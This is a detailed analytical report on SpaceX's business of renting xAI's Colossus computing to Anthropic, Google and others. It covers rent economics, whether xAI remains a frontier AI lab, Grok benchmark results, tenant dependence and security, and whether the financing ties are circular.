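The rentals very probably made an accounting profit from the start, because they use chips that SpaceX would otherwise have kept for itself and the rent exceeds the estimated cost of owning them. By the third quarter, they also covered the AI segment's remaining losses, including the cost of developing Grok. Paying for the new chips SpaceX keeps buying is a harder test.

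It won't do so in the fourth quarter. If all the contracts run as agreed, SpaceX will collect about $11.4 billion of rent, or roughly $10 billion after the running costs estimated earlier. The actual figure may be somewhat lower because the July contracts are still ramping up. The table compares the $10 billion with several possible levels of capital spending, assuming AI's share of the total is the same as in the third quarter.

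| Company capital spending in the fourth quarter, $ billion | AI part, $ billion | Shortfall after rent, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 18.4 | 15.4 | 5 |
| 22 | 18.4 | 8 |
| 35 | 29.3 | 19 |
| 40 | 33.5 | 23 |

The lowest figure is SpaceX's second-quarter spending, which Johnsen said in August was a good guide to the next two quarters. The second figure is what remains of the roughly $70 billion that analysts expected SpaceX to spend in 2026. Spending of $35 billion to $40 billion would be about twice the third-quarter level and would use up about a fifth of June's cash in a single quarter. Spending that much is plausible if SpaceX has started buying equipment for its much larger expansion in 2027.

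When rent will cover SpaceX's AI capital spending depends on how quickly new chips earn back their cost and how fast the company expands. Suppose the spending stays at $16.4 billion a quarter, and each quarter's purchases start earning rent three months later. If they pay for themselves in a year, as Johnsen claims, each quarter's purchases would bring in $4.1 billion a quarter. Four quarters of purchases would together bring in $16.4 billion a quarter, enough to pay for the next quarter's purchases. SpaceX reached roughly this level of spending in the second quarter of 2026, so rent would start to cover it around the second quarter of 2027.

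If payback takes two years, that would happen a year later, in the second quarter of 2028. Both dates leave out rent from the older clusters, which would make them earlier, and the chips SpaceX keeps for Grok, which would make them later. They also assume that SpaceX replaces every customer who leaves with one paying a similar price.

SpaceX plans to increase its spending. At $50 million per megawatt, adding 10 gigawatts in 2027 would cost $500 billion, five times the cash and securities it held in June. Even if the chips paid for themselves within a year, SpaceX would have to pay for most of them before the rent came in. It would need to borrow heavily, sell more shares or persuade customers to pay in advance. The analysts' forecast of $197.4 billion for the whole company in 2028 suggests they expect it to build much more slowly.

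The rentals would pay for themselves sooner if SpaceX expanded more slowly. At December's rates, they would bring in about $12 billion a quarter after running costs. SpaceX would then need about 10 months to recover the $40 billion it spent on AI in the first nine months of 2026. But it may not be able to slow down quickly if rents fall, because some of its spending commitments can't be canceled, according to The Primer Desk.

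## Whether xAI is still a frontier AI lab

xAI still trains models close to the best available, so it counts as a frontier AI lab, though a trailing one that earns most of its revenue as a landlord. In August 2026 its Grok 4.6 model tied for first place on an independent test. By November Musk was conceding that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 5, the model that is supposed to catch up, was due in the first quarter of 2026 and had not appeared by early December.

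### The case that xAI has become a landlord

Cory Johnson, chief market strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, argued in August that SpaceX has computing to rent out because Grok has failed to impress in a very competitive market. Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) quotes him as saying that renting is good for SpaceX in the short run but "not as good a business as having a great large language model".

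SpaceX could explain the first rental without admitting any weakness. Colossus I has a mix of chips that makes it awkward for training one large model, so xAI lost little by moving out. Saleem reports in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs* that xAI was using just 11% of the computing power available there. But Colossus II has the newer, more uniform chips that xAI wanted for Grok, and by mid-June tenants had probably taken more than half of them. Saleem asks why SpaceX would rent these out if Grok needs them to stay competitive, and whether the company is slowly giving up on its own model.

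Many of the people who built Grok have left. Half of xAI's twelve founders, who included Musk, had gone by mid-February 2026. Two leading researchers, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left within ten days of the SpaceX purchase. Musk has been focused on construction. In October he told investors that he often spent four days a week in Memphis, working day and night to get Colossus II running, according to 金融界.

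The AI segment also seems to earn most of its revenue by renting out computing. Anthropic and Reflection alone probably supplied 56% of the segment's revenue in the third quarter, before counting anything from Google. If all the contracts run as agreed, rent will make up nearly 90% in December.

Musk has also become more modest about Grok. In September 2025 he wrote that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". Ten months later he called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" and said he had been wrong about it, according to *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026). In August he told investors to expect "maybe 10%" of SpaceX's computing to go to training Grok, with the share falling over time. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that on November 10 he called Anthropic's Opus 5.5 a "masterpiece" and said Grok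 4.8 would trail it. Musk rarely undersells his own products, so these statements are more convincing than most of what he says about Grok.

### The case that xAI is still a lab

xAI is releasing models too quickly to have given up on them. Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026 and Grok 4.6 in August. By mid-September, Musk was discussing the strengths and weaknesses of Grok 4.7, and xAI had nearly finished training Grok 4.8. Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

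xAI is also training much larger models. In April Musk said that Colossus II was training seven models at once, the two largest with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. Training runs of this size occupy a lot of chips that SpaceX could otherwise rent out, and a landlord would have no reason to pay for them.

A company that only rented out computing would also have no need for the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX bought for $60 billion in shares. That is as much as SpaceX would collect from all its computing customers in about 13 months at December's rates. The two companies were working together before the purchase was complete. Peers reports in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* that they jointly introduced Grok 4.5 as a model for coding and other work that businesses pay for. Cursor gives xAI a large group of professional users and a record of which AI suggestions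 they accept, which is useful for training a coding model.

The purchase of Cursor is weaker evidence about Grok itself, because Cursor built its business partly by giving programmers access to other companies' models, including Claude. SpaceX could run it that way without a leading model of its own.

SpaceX has consistently described the rentals as a use for spare capacity. Finance chief Bret Johnsen told investors in August that the company had "monetized available compute capacity", and most of the contracts let SpaceX take the chips back after giving notice. In its prospectus, SpaceX argues that owning its data centers lets it "train and iterate our frontier models at lower cost and higher velocity". On this view, tenants pay for infrastructure that would otherwise sit idle until Grok needs it.

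Taking chips back may be harder than the contracts suggest. Musk wrote in July that he would never cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly". SpaceX would also lose the rent, which it increasingly relies on to pay for construction.

### What the 11% figure measures

The 11% figure sounds as if xAI had left nine chips out of ten switched off. It probably means something else.

Engineers can measure how well they use a cluster by counting the chips that are working on a job, or by recording how much of the time each chip is active. A chip can be active all day and still get little done if it spends much of that time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A stricter measure, model FLOPs utilization, compares the useful arithmetic in a training run with the most the chips could do in theory. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

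Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, that the model processes. Utilization is therefore:

(6 × parameters used per token × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

Training a model that uses 600 billion parameters for each token on 60 trillion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations. xAI hasn't published such figures for Grok 5, but these are plausible for a very large model, since most very large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A cluster of 110,000 GB200s can in theory do about 2.75 × 10²⁰ operations a second, so the training time depends on utilization as follows.

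| Utilization | Training time, days |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 |
| 40% | 23 |
| 11% | 83 |

No large training run gets near 100%. Google reported 46% for its PaLM model in 2022, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 in 2024. An 11% score on a comparable run would be poor.

Saleem's figure is a share of "total available FLOPs", which fits this measure better than it fits a count of idle chips. But he doesn't say which jobs or what period the figure covers, both of which affect it. Inference normally uses a much smaller share than training, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token and does little arithmetic in between. Modern training also includes long stretches in which the model generates answers and learns from the ones that score well, and this lowers the share for the same reason. An average over all of xAI's work could therefore be low even if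 its main training runs were efficient.

Nvidia's chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an engineer who measures a run's utilization against the 8-bit peak gets half the figure they would get against the 16-bit peak.

If 11% is model FLOPs utilization, it shows that xAI used its chips inefficiently, not that it had too little work for them. That reflects poorly on xAI as a lab, but xAI can fix it. At 40% utilization, the roughly 210,000 GPUs not rented to known tenants in mid-June would do more useful work than all 670,000 would at 11%. The actual difference would be larger because most of the chips at Colossus I are older and slower.

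xAI has been trying to fix the problem. It spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training and running models in C and C++, programming languages that give engineers close control over the hardware. Engineers who had worked on Starlink and Starship helped, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Musk has said that Grok 4.8 was the product of the new software, but neither he nor xAI has published a new utilization figure.

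If 11% instead means the share of chips in use, about 205,000 of the GPUs at Colossus I were idle, and Johnson would be right that SpaceX had a large surplus. This reading is harder to reconcile with xAI's report of jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs in February 2025, although xAI's needs could have changed by the following spring.

### How much computing xAI keeps

A small share of a fast-growing total can still be a lot of computing. When xAI released Grok 4 in mid-2025, its data centers had a nameplate capacity of 0.4 gigawatts. Musk forecast 2.5 to 3 gigawatts for the end of 2026, according to 金融界's account of the October results call. A tenth of that would be 0.25 to 0.3 gigawatts, or about two thirds of xAI's capacity when it released Grok 4.

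Musk's 10% also covers only training. When an analyst asked how SpaceX would divide its computing in 2027, he said that far more would be used for inference "or for renting training and inference compute to others", according to SpaceX's transcript. The other 90% therefore includes running Grok for its users, and he didn't say how much of it SpaceX would rent out.

The contracts allow a rough estimate. At about two kilowatts for each of the newer GPUs, the chips that Anthropic, Google and Reflection rent need about 0.8 gigawatts. The unnamed customers who signed in July and September would need another 0.5 gigawatts if they pay Google's price per chip, or 0.9 if they pay $6.75 per chip per hour, the going rate for a one-year contract in July. The table shows how many gigawatts this would leave for Grok, Cursor and any chips not yet rented.

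| Total capacity | Left if the unnamed customers pay Google's price | Left if they pay $6.75 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.87 (Epoch AI's projection for early 2027) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 (low end of Musk's forecast) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3.0 (high end of Musk's forecast) | 1.7 | 1.3 |

If Musk's forecast is right, xAI will start 2027 with at least twice the computing it had in mid-2025, even after supplying all its known tenants. If Epoch AI's estimate is closer, xAI could have as little as half its mid-2025 computing. Epoch AI counts only the two Memphis-area sites, so its figure may be too low, but Musk has announced capacity prematurely in the past. His forecast depends on installing about 200,000 GB300s, or some 0.4 gigawatts, every month for the rest of the year, which is as much as SpaceX added in the entire second quarter.

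The plans for 2027 are more favorable to Grok. Musk told investors in October that SpaceX would finish the world's most powerful training cluster by the end of June, with 440,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. He expects it to make Grok a very competitive model, and possibly the best. At two kilowatts per chip, which is what a GB300 needs, the cluster would draw about 0.9 gigawatts, over twice what the whole company had in mid-2025. Vera Rubin chips draw more than GB300s, so the actual figure would be higher.

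The cluster also fits the 10% figure fairly well. If SpaceX adds 10 gigawatts evenly through 2027, it will have about 8 by the middle of the year, and the cluster's 0.9 gigawatts would be a little over a tenth of that. So Musk's small percentage doesn't mean he is planning a small training program.

However, whether xAI is at the frontier depends on what its competitors have, and they are growing too. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google cover far more computing than it rents from SpaceX. Much of that computing will go to serving customers, but Anthropic can move chips between that and training, just as xAI can.

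### How good the Grok models are

Grok's best independent result came in August 2026, when Grok 4.6 scored 59 on the Agentic Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The score tied Claude Opus 5 and beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). The index measures how well a model uses tools and carries out tasks with many steps. Because the testing was independent and covered work that Google's and Anthropic's business customers want, the result is good evidence that xAI was close to the frontier in at least one important area.

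Grok 4.6 also came first on CursorBench 3.2, a coding test. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reproduces the scores and costs below from a post that Musk shared.

| Model | Score | Cost per task, $ |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 70.8% | 2.81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.5% | 17.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0% | 8.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% | 5.69 |

This result deserves less weight because the benchmark belongs to Cursor, which SpaceX was buying and which had helped introduce the previous Grok model. The top three scores are also within a point of each other, so their order could easily change on another set of tasks. The price gap is much larger. Grok's price for the work was about a sixth of Fable 5's, so many companies would choose it even if it were slightly worse. But SpaceX may be keeping its prices low to attract users.

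Grok seems to have lost ground since August. In mid-September Musk rated Grok 4.7 about level with Opus 5.0 but not with Opus 5.1, and said its handling of images and other media needed fixing. He hoped Grok 4.9 would match Claude Fable and OpenAI's Astra. Two months later he rated Grok 4.8 below Opus 5.5. xAI had improved its model, but Anthropic had improved Opus at least as quickly. In early December several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing, and people outside Anthropic were already sharing what they believed to be output from Opus 5.6, according to 新智元.

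There are no known independent scores for Grok 4.7 or 4.8, so the evidence for the autumn is mainly Musk's own claims. His ratings put Grok one or more versions behind Anthropic's Opus line, which is not Anthropic's strongest. Only a few companies are that close to the leaders. A business choosing a cheap coding assistant may not notice a gap of a few months, but one that wants the most capable model will go elsewhere.

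### Research spending and staff

SpaceX's accounts don't suggest that it is winding down its AI work. The AI segment's costs rose by $1.6 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Johnsen attributed the increase mainly to research and development and the computing it used.

In the third quarter the segment had revenue of $7.56 billion and adjusted EBITDA of $4.95 billion, so it spent about $2.6 billion before depreciation and share-based pay, which was $1.2 billion more than in the previous quarter. At an estimated $1.00 an hour per GPU, running Anthropic's and Reflection's chips would have cost about $750 million. Most of the remaining $1.9 billion presumably went to Grok, X and Cursor, though some went to preparing and running Google's chips.

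These figures don't separate research spending from Cursor's costs, advertising staff at X or the electricity used to answer Grok users' questions. Research spending is also an unreliable guide to research effort, because most of it pays for computing. When SpaceX moves a cluster from training Grok to serving Anthropic, its research costs fall even if every researcher stays.

Losing founders is serious for a young lab because a few experienced people often decide how to design a large training run, and a bad decision can waste months of computing on tens of thousands of chips. But xAI still produced competitive models after the February departures, releasing Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. It has also gained Cursor's engineers and borrowed others from the rest of SpaceX. Rocket and satellite engineers can help make software faster and more reliable, but they are less obvious replacements for researchers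 who know how to make a model reason better.

### Grok's users and revenue

Grok had 117 million monthly users at the time of SpaceX's May prospectus, out of 550 million across Grok and X, according to a summary on daily.dev. This count doesn't measure how much they use it or whether they pay. Business use rose after the release of Grok 4.5. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in August that the number of tokens customers used had tripled, but she didn't say from what level.

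SpaceX has higher hopes for Grok Bot, an AI agent meant to work on a company's team like another employee. Musk said in October that he had never seen a product grow so fast, and that it might eventually use most of SpaceX's computing. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agent had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November, but that Musk called its costs "unsustainably high" compared with its revenue.

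Those 800,000 users would each have to pay $1,150 a month to bring in as much as Google's rent. Google pays SpaceX about $8,400 a month for each GPU, so if a Grok Bot subscription were, say, $100 a month, one GPU would have to serve 84 users to match the rent, and that leaves out all costs except the chip and its upkeep. Grok Bot may match the rent as SpaceX makes it cheaper to run. Until then, every chip that SpaceX moves from a tenant to Grok Bot reduces its profit, so it has a strong reason to keep renting out chips whatever its plans for Grok.

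SpaceX's published figures don't separate Grok's revenue from computing rent. 金融界 reports that combined revenue from AI products and infrastructure was $7.02 billion in the third quarter, up from $359 million a year earlier. About $4.2 billion was probably rent from Anthropic and Reflection. That leaves at most $2.8 billion for Grok and Cursor, and less if Google was already paying. If Google paid half its full fee on average, Grok and Cursor brought in about $1.4 billion. That would be a respectable software business, though SpaceX acquired a good part of it by buying Cursor.

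The share of revenue that comes from rent is a poor test of whether xAI is a lab. A single tenant can add hundreds of millions of dollars a month as soon as the chips it rents are ready, while revenue from a new model grows gradually as customers sign up. Most frontier labs trained strong models years before they had much revenue. The share is better evidence of which business SpaceX's managers most need to keep.

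### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

A company can rent out chips and still build leading models. Google does both on a much larger scale, but it sets aside computing for its best models before it supplies cloud customers.

SpaceX hasn't described a similar order of priority. Its tenants have contracts for fixed numbers of chips, so if construction is late, SpaceX has to either take chips from Grok or break a promise to a customer, and Grok is easier to delay. This difference from Google matters more than the share of chips each company rents out.

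Amazon and Microsoft show what xAI could become if Grok falls further behind. Both develop their own models, Nova at Amazon and MAI at Microsoft, but Amazon has relied heavily on Anthropic's models and Microsoft on OpenAI's. They still do well from AI because each rents computing to its AI partner and sells that partner's models to its cloud customers. Each also owns part of its partner, so it gains if the partner's models succeed.

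SpaceX would have a weaker version of that business. It isn't known to own any of Anthropic, so apart from rent it gets nothing from Claude's success. It has no comparable set of ordinary cloud services to keep customers from leaving when chips become cheaper. It has also decided to build only with Nvidia's chips, according to its August transcript, whereas Google and Amazon design their own and can offer tenants a cheaper alternative. A good Grok model is therefore worth more to SpaceX than Nova is to Amazon, because it would give SpaceX something to sell that other owners of Nvidia chips don't have.

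### Grok 5 and the results that would decide

Musk has been promising Grok 5 for more than a year. At an investment conference in November 2025, he said it would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, and would work with text, images, video and sound. He gave it a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually taken to mean an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. At the time, it was due in the first quarter of 2026.

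In April Musk announced the 6-trillion and 10-trillion-parameter models, without saying which would become Grok 5. In August he said Grok 5 would be out by the end of the year. He also said xAI would train it on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, to make it "by far the best engineer". On November 10 he predicted Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 in perhaps two or three months, which would be January or February 2027. 新智元 reported on December 7 that Grok 5 was still unreleased.

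A larger model may well be better, but the extra parameters help only if xAI has enough good data and training time to use them. A larger model also costs more to run. SpaceX's engineering records could make Grok unusually good at designing rockets and satellites without helping much with the office work and programming that most customers pay for.

The most informative result will be how Grok 5 scores on independent tests against the best models available when it comes out. Beating Opus 5.5 in February would mean less if Anthropic had released two better models by then. The table lists the results that would support each view.

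| Result to watch | Would support the lab view | Would support the landlord view |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 5, early 2027 | Among the top few models in independent tests | Another long delay, or scores well below the leaders |
| Vera Rubin training cluster, mid-2027 | xAI trains Grok on all or most of it | SpaceX rents out a large part of it |
| Use of the notice clauses, from January 2027 | SpaceX ends a profitable rental to get chips for Grok | SpaceX keeps renewing while Grok is short of chips |
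| Grok and Cursor revenue during 2027 | It grows faster than rent, at prices that cover its costs | It grows only while SpaceX subsidizes it |

Keeping the cluster for its own training would be the strongest sign after Grok 5 itself that xAI is still a frontier lab, because SpaceX would give up so much rent. At the price Google pays per GPU, 440,000 GPUs would bring in about $3.7 billion a month. A company that turned that down to train its own model would clearly be doing more than renting out computing. SpaceX's use of the notice clauses would be less conclusive. It could end a rental to find a tenant that pays more, and it wouldn't need to take chips back for training if it added new ones fast enough for itself and its tenants.

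## What each company risks by dealing with a competitor

Anthropic has the most to lose if its dealings with SpaceX go wrong. In October 2026 it disclosed that its rent would reach about $3.1 billion a month by December, two and a half times the fee in SpaceX's prospectus. Google could replace its SpaceX chips much more easily than Anthropic could. SpaceX risks strengthening Grok's competitors. It could also lose its two largest known tenants at about the same time, because both will be free to give notice by the end of March 2027.

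### How much Anthropic now depends on SpaceX

Anthropic disclosed the larger rental on October 26 in the prospectus for its own share offering. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares those terms with those in SpaceX's final prospectus.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, expected in December |
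| Total | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The May version of SpaceX's prospectus had mentioned no initial period at all, so Anthropic's commitment has become firmer as well as larger.

At the new rate, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing from all its suppliers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

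### What losing the chips would mean

Losing the SpaceX chips on 90 days' notice would be inconvenient for Google. It builds equivalent capacity of its own in about 16 days, and it can run Gemini on TPUs. Cloud customers whose software needs Nvidia chips would be harder to move, so Google would probably have to turn some business away for a few months or take chips from its own projects.

Anthropic would have far more computing to replace, but it is well prepared to move work elsewhere. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign jobs to Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google chips at different suppliers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. Anthropic could therefore keep Claude running on chips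 it normally reserves for research, but this would delay its next model and help xAI.

Inference is easier to move, once engineers have checked that the model's answers are as good on the new chips. Training is harder to move, even though the data can be copied quickly. For example, if a company is training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 60 trillion tokens of text, a saved copy of the run takes up about 30 terabytes, including the extra numbers the software keeps for each parameter, and the text takes up about 240 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer all of it in six hours.

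The company would then need another cluster of the same size. Training could resume within days if it had the same chips, but adapting the run to a different type of chip could take weeks. Ninety days is probably enough for that work but far too short to build a replacement data center.

Anthropic's position should improve during 2027. AMD is to supply it with up to 2 gigawatts, the first half by mid-2027, and the data-center company TeraWulf is due to add about 400 megawatts from late that year. In July, capefearadvisors argued that Anthropic would drop SpaceX's chips first once this capacity arrived, because it would already have paid for the rest. Anthropic's decision to rent much more from SpaceX by October suggests it doesn't expect to have spare computing capacity soon.

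### Musk's conditions for taking chips back

Musk has said that SpaceX might take computing back if there is a severe shortage. In early May, shortly after the Anthropic deal, he also wrote that "we reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called the condition a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

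The press release didn't include the condition, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that it was in the contract. SpaceX's description of the Google agreement doesn't mention it either, although Musk's post referred to AI companies in general.

If the contracts do contain such a clause, it matters most before the normal right to terminate with notice begins. After that, SpaceX can end either company's agreement without giving a reason, so the clause would only let it act faster. That speed would still matter, because a company that loses its chips overnight may have to cut off users it could have moved elsewhere with 90 days' notice.

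Musk has since played down the threat. When someone on X suggested in July that he could cripple Anthropic, he replied "That's not my style", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*. SpaceX also has a record of launching satellites for companies that compete with Starlink. But Musk changes his mind quickly. He went from calling Anthropic "evil" to doing business with it in three months, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The rent is a better safeguard than his assurances, because SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion a month by cutting Anthropic off.

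### What SpaceX can learn about its tenants

Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, Forlini reports. SpaceX is in a similar position.

The owner of a data center can learn a lot about a tenant without reading its files. The owner knows how many chips the tenant has, how urgently the tenant wants more and what it will pay. The owner can also measure electricity use. A large training run draws power around the clock, with sudden dips when thousands of chips pause together, while the power used for inference rises and falls with users' working hours. SpaceX could therefore make a reasonable guess at when a tenant had finished training a model, which would help it plan a Grok release.

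Power readings don't reveal the model's parameters, the training data or what users ask. Someone would have to break into the machines to get those. Tenants normally encrypt stored files and network traffic and keep the keys themselves. But a chip has to work on decrypted data, so a model is most exposed while it is running.

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The hardware stops the owner's software from reading the memory a tenant is using, and encrypts data entering or leaving the GPU. It also produces a signed report, called an attestation, which lets the tenant check that the machine is genuine and running the expected software before sending it secrets. Nvidia has offered this on its data-center GPUs since the H100.

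Confidential computing is weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD servers. With equipment costing under $1,000, they recorded traffic between the processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations, which let them make an unprotected Nvidia GPU appear protected. SpaceX controls the buildings, so its tenants also need locked enclosures, cameras and limits on who may touch the machines. A thief would need to succeed only once, because a 2-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a single drive.

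Neither Google nor Anthropic has said which of these protections it uses at SpaceX. Google's contract confirms that Google owns its models and data, which would help it in court after a theft. SpaceX also has a strong reason not to steal, since one proven theft could drive away most of its tenants. SpaceX is much more likely to learn about its competitors' plans than to steal their models.

SpaceX also has an easier way to study Claude. Programmers use Claude through Cursor, which SpaceX now owns, so Cursor routinely handles many of Claude's answers. Anthropic's standard terms forbid customers from using those answers to build competing models, but Anthropic would find it hard to detect violations.

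### What SpaceX risks

SpaceX is renting its competitors computing power, the resource they are shortest of. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned just over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. If that ratio held for the chips it rents from SpaceX, $3.1 billion of monthly rent would support about $6.4 billion of monthly revenue, several times what Grok and Cursor probably earn in a quarter. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratio is an average across all of Anthropic's computing.

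Refusing to rent to Anthropic would have delayed its access to chips somewhat, but probably not stopped it. Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure, most of it with other suppliers. SpaceX would have lost the rent that helps pay for its next training cluster.

The greater danger to Grok is inside SpaceX, where every project now competes with a paying tenant for computing. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has sidelined Grok Imagine, which generates pictures and video, and has warned engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offense. This discipline may help a lab that has used its chips inefficiently, but it also makes it harder to justify experiments that might take a year to produce results.

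SpaceX depends more on Anthropic than its prospectus suggested. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Customer B, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. That was about $5.0 billion, or $1.3 billion more than three months at Anthropic's original fee. Anthropic's payments left only about $1.1 billion of the quarter's AI revenue for Google's ramp-up, Cursor and any growth in Grok. Google and Anthropic together therefore provided at most 42% of SpaceX's revenue, so Udinmwen's claim that they provide more than half is too high for that quarter.

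Anthropic will pay nearly half of December's rent on its new terms, whereas it would have paid about 27% on the original ones. Its share will be almost 60% if its larger rental includes one of the two unnamed contracts from July and September. Its payments will increase by $1.85 billion a month, which is enough to include either contract but not both.

SpaceX told the SEC in June that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because computing was so scarce. The first test of that claim came in November. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* relays a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic won't renew its rental of about 50,000 H200 chips, the same number SpaceX has at Colossus I. SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market price that week.

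That is close to the $5.27 an hour that Anthropic probably paid on average under the original deal, so SpaceX may lose little income if it finds a tenant. But having to undercut the market suggests that redeploying the chips isn't quite as easy as SpaceX told the SEC.

SpaceX also cut its prices for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Google pays about the same for a far larger order, so it no longer appears to get a volume discount. If prices fall further, Google would have a good reason to renegotiate or leave.

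AI computing may be getting easier to rent. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers say some AI startups are quietly trying to sublet servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that US limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may free up more capacity for American labs.

If Google and Anthropic both left and SpaceX had to rent out their chips for 40% less, it would lose about $19 billion a year, slightly more than its 2025 revenue.

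### Who owns and pays whom

Alphabet held 555 million SpaceX shares at the end of September (界面, *谷歌母公司Alphabet三季度13F持仓规模达883亿美元，SpaceX为第一大持仓*, 2026). That stake is about 4% of SpaceX and was worth roughly $73 billion at the early December price. Alphabet invested $900 million in the company in 2015 (BNN Bloomberg, *Alphabet’s SpaceX bet grows 100-fold over a decade to US$94 billion*, 2026). Its stake was worth $94.1 billion at the end of June, when Alphabet was still barred from selling most of the shares (Dina, *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares*, 2026).

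Google also owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents, though Anthropic has since raised a lot of money from other investors. Google has an option to buy another $10 billion of shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*, 2026) and can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). Google's formal influence is probably small, because Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners.

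Anthropic also pays Google. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus includes commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud and more than $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google produce the chips.

| From | To | Payment or investment |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SpaceX | Rent of $920 million a month, up to $30.4 billion at the full fee |
| Google | SpaceX | Shares worth about $73 billion |
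| Anthropic | SpaceX | Rent of about $3.1 billion a month from December, up to $120.5 billion in total |
| Google | Anthropic | Existing shares, a $10 billion option and $30 billion of funding that can depend on revenue |
| Anthropic | Google | $111 billion committed to Google Cloud |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | More than $160 billion committed for TPUs |

### Whether the financing is circular

Financing is circular when a supplier gives a customer money that the customer spends on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales then look stronger than outside demand justifies.

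The relationship between Google and Anthropic can fairly be called circular in part, because Google funds Anthropic and Anthropic buys Google's computing. Broadcom's arrangement is more clearly circular, because Broadcom is to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward the rent on its chips, with the 9% interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. In a smaller loop involving SpaceX, Nvidia invested in Reflection, which rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX.

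Google's contract with SpaceX doesn't fit the term "circular financing". Google bought its SpaceX shares 11 years earlier for less than one month's rent, and SpaceX isn't known to be using new money from Google to buy anything from Google. The payments are ordinary spending by a profitable company with customers waiting.

Anthropic may pay some of its rent with money from Google and other investors, but it also had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter, so its customers could pay for much of the rent.

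These ties mean that one company's trouble would spread to the others, even where the money doesn't go in a circle. If demand for Claude fell, Google could lose cloud revenue and see its Anthropic shares fall in value, while SpaceX could lose its largest tenant. SpaceX's shares, some of which Google owns, would then probably fall too. A 4% drop would reduce the value of Google's SpaceX stake by about $2.9 billion, slightly more than three months of rent. That gives Google a modest reason to avoid a sudden, public exit from its contract.

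### Competition concerns

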